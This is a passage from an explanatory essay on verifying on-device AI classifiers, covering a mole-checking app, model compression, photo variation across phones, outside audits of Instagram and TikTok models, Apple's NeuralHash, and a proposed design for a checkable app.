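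These figures need independent confirmation. If an explanation needs 1,000 runs, 127 milliseconds leaves about an eighth of a millisecond for each. The driver-monitoring classifier needed almost 60 milliseconds on a newer device. A tiny network for vital signs might be fast enough, but an image network on a Raspberry Pi probably would not be. Singh and Roy also write that latency "decreased" to 51 milliseconds without the tests, although that is more than 42.

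Reusing explanations is risky for moles in any case, because a stored heatmap shows how the network responded to someone else's mole, and two similar moles can get the same label for different reasons. There were also only fifteen tests. If each counted as a match or a mismatch and all fifteen matched, the mismatch rate on such inputs could still be as high as 18%, by the formula used for the 300 error-free cases. The woman's photo would also have to leave her phone, and Singh and Roy acknowledge that stored explanations may reveal sensitive information.

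### When the server explains a different network

Developers usually compress a network to fit it on a small device. *Quantisation* stores each weight as one of a small number of values, often 256, and *pruning* deletes weights that seem to contribute little. The compressed network is a slightly different model from the original, which may be the version that runs on the server.

Suppose the app flags moles that score 0.05 or more. The original network scores the woman's mole 0.052 and the compressed one scores it 0.048, so her phone displays "harmless" while the server explains why the mole is suspicious. She would at least notice that something was wrong. If both networks labelled the mole harmless but the compressed one relied less on colour, she would have no warning. The server's explanation could be faithful to the original network but misdescribe how the compressed one on her phone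 labelled the mole.

The provider can avoid this by running the compressed network on the server as well. The phone would send a fingerprint of its weights, the exact pixel values and its score, and the server would explain the label only if it got the same score. The rest of the software has to match too. On a microcontroller, each operation can run through a general-purpose routine or one the chip's maker has optimised, so *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* compared every deployed model with the general-purpose routines before using that model's measurements.

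### The same mole on different phones

Two phones running identical networks can classify the same object differently because their photos of it differ. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the same network classified every photo. For 14–17% of the pictures, the network classified at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly.

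Every phone's accuracy was between 59% and 64%, but these similar scores did not reveal how the phones differed on individual pictures. Two phones can have the same accuracy if each gets ten pictures right that the other gets wrong. Even photos that one phone took a second apart, without anyone touching it, could get different labels. In one pair, the network labeled a water bottle "bubble" in the first photo and "water bottle" in the second.

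To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos from two of the phones and changed one step at a time.

| What they varied | Photos with both a right and a wrong result |
|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.7% |
| Program that turned the raw data into a picture | 14.1% |

These figures are about compressing the photo, not the network. The processors and operating systems did not seem to matter much. Training the network on noisier or more varied photos reduced the disagreement by up to about 75%.

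Skin photos show a similar problem. In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (2023), Marsden, Morgan and colleagues photographed 611 suspicious lesions with three phones, each with the same magnifying lens. One version of DERM then analysed all the photos centrally, so any differences came from the photos. Its labels agreed in 72.9% of cases between the two iPhones, but in only 60.3% and 61.7% between the Samsung and each iPhone. Several of the authors work for the company that makes DERM, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

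Some disagreements would not change what a patient should do. DERM chooses between several diagnoses, and if it names one cancer instead of another, the patient should see a doctor either way. Its ability to separate cancers from other lesions was also similar on all three phones. But it recognised 86.4% of atypical lesions in the older iPhone's photos and only 38.1% in the Samsung's, so a test on one phone is weak evidence of how well it works on another. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* used only an iPhone and acknowledges that it could not check whether Android phones would have done better or worse.

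### Outsiders examine Instagram, TikTok and Apple

West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, ran one of the most thorough outside tests of on-device models. They modified Android to log the functions that Instagram and TikTok called, and searched the logs for signs of a classifier, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1. They then traced the path from image to output and fed in their own test images. They tested the models through queries alone because they thought copying the weights would infringe the companies' intellectual property.

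TikTok's model estimated people's age and sex whenever the camera was open, even if the user had not selected a filter. Researchers showed a phone about 45,000 labelled photos of faces over two weeks. The median age estimate for children under three was 13 years. The model's estimates of sex were least certain for Black people. Results from Cidon and colleagues suggest that some of the errors may have come from photographing a screen.

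Instagram's model scored each image for 512 concepts as soon as a user selected it for a short video, before the user posted the video. On computer-generated faces, it ranked a person with glasses above one without glasses 94% of the time for White men but 78% of the time for Asian women. The "great wall of china" score was higher for Asian women than for other groups, though every face had a plain grey background.

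Query access did not reveal what the companies did with these results. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, an article by members of the team in Communications of the ACM, reports no evidence that TikTok's estimates left the phone. This is only modest reassurance, because both apps seemed to run fewer functions when the researchers' analysis tool was attached, so an app can detect an audit even without a server. After publishing their work, the researchers found a new Instagram model with more than 1,500 concepts, so their audit no longer covered everything the app did. They propose app store labels that state what an on-device model analyses, when it runs and what its results are for, but do not say who would check them.

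In August 2021, Apple proposed that iPhones check each photo bound for its online storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network called NeuralHash would have turned each photo into a short code that stayed the same if someone resized the picture. Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches.

Within two weeks, a programmer found a version of NeuralHash already present on iPhones and rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. Others soon produced unrelated images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Outsiders could not test that check or read the list, which Apple planned to store on phones in encrypted form. Many critics feared that governments would have other images added to the list, and testing the network could not have ruled that out.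 Apple postponed the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

### A design for the mole app

A developer could use these lessons to build a mole app that the woman can partly check herself.

| Part of the app | What she can check | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Compact network with a published checklist | Whether the signs it lists match her mole and lead to the label | How the network judged each sign |
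| Several photos, a confidence score and the option to give no label | Whether the label changes from one photo to the next | Whether a consistent label is right |
| Signed record on the phone | Whether anyone has altered the record | Whether the app recorded the truth in the first place |
| Pinned version | Whether the recorded photo gives the same label again | Whether that version is accurate |
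| Fuller explanation on request | How the score responds when part of the photo changes | Whether the network missed a sign that matters |

The network and the checklist would work as in the two-part app described earlier, and the same run could also produce a class activation map. If the app reports an even colour but the user can see two colours, she has a reason to distrust a "harmless" label.

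The app would check that the photo is sharp and centred, as SkinVision does, and then ask for two more. If any of the three reached the threshold, it would recommend seeing a doctor. If the scores varied widely or came close to the threshold, it would give no label and refer the user to a doctor or a remote dermatologist. Using three photos this way would cause more false alarms. If the app wrongly flags 5% of harmless moles from one photo, it would flag between 5% and 14% from three, depending on how often the errors coincide ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$).

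Flagging low-confidence results would catch many of the unstable cases, because in the experiment by Cidon and colleagues the network's confidence was usually low for photos it classified differently on different phones. It would miss some cases, since for some photos the confidence was very high on one phone but not on another. The developer should therefore calibrate the confidence score on each common phone model, and the app should warn users whose phones are untested.

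For each label, the phone would store the original photo, the score, the threshold and the other details needed to reconstruct the label. It should also keep the exact numbers that the network received, so that the label can still be reproduced if the phone's photo processing later changes. The input for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes ($224 \times 224 \times 3$ bytes), so storing the inputs for three photos a month would take less than 6 megabytes a year.

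A protected chip in the phone would sign a fingerprint of the record, so any later change to the record would be detectable. The phone could also send the fingerprint, but not the photo, to an independent service that records the date. When a dermatologist finds a melanoma in November, the woman could prove that her record of the "harmless" label dates from March. She would still need a backup, because the fingerprint cannot restore a record lost with the phone.

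Pinning a version means keeping its exact weights, threshold and software. Dehghani and colleagues set aside 1,500 kilobytes for their network, so ten old versions of a similar size would need about 15 megabytes. Rerunning a pinned version should reproduce a result more reliably on the user's phone than on a server, because other users' traffic does not affect the phone and a quantised network can do most of its arithmetic in whole numbers, whose sum does not depend on the order of addition.

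The app should use old versions only for reruns, since they may have faults that updates have fixed. After each update, it could run the new version on her stored photos and tell her if a label changes. If the April version flagged the March photo, she could see a doctor seven months earlier than if she waited until the mole worried her.

If she wants a fuller explanation, the phone could run LIME in the background in about 50 seconds. It could then test the heatmap by blurring the highlighted patches in 20 steps and restoring them in another 20, which would take two more seconds. She could also query the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Their method would need five queries to test a single feature, which would take a quarter of a second, and 20,000 to test ten features that may act together, which would take about 17 minutes. If she agreed to send the photo to a server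 to save time, her phone could compare the server's score with its own before displaying the explanation.
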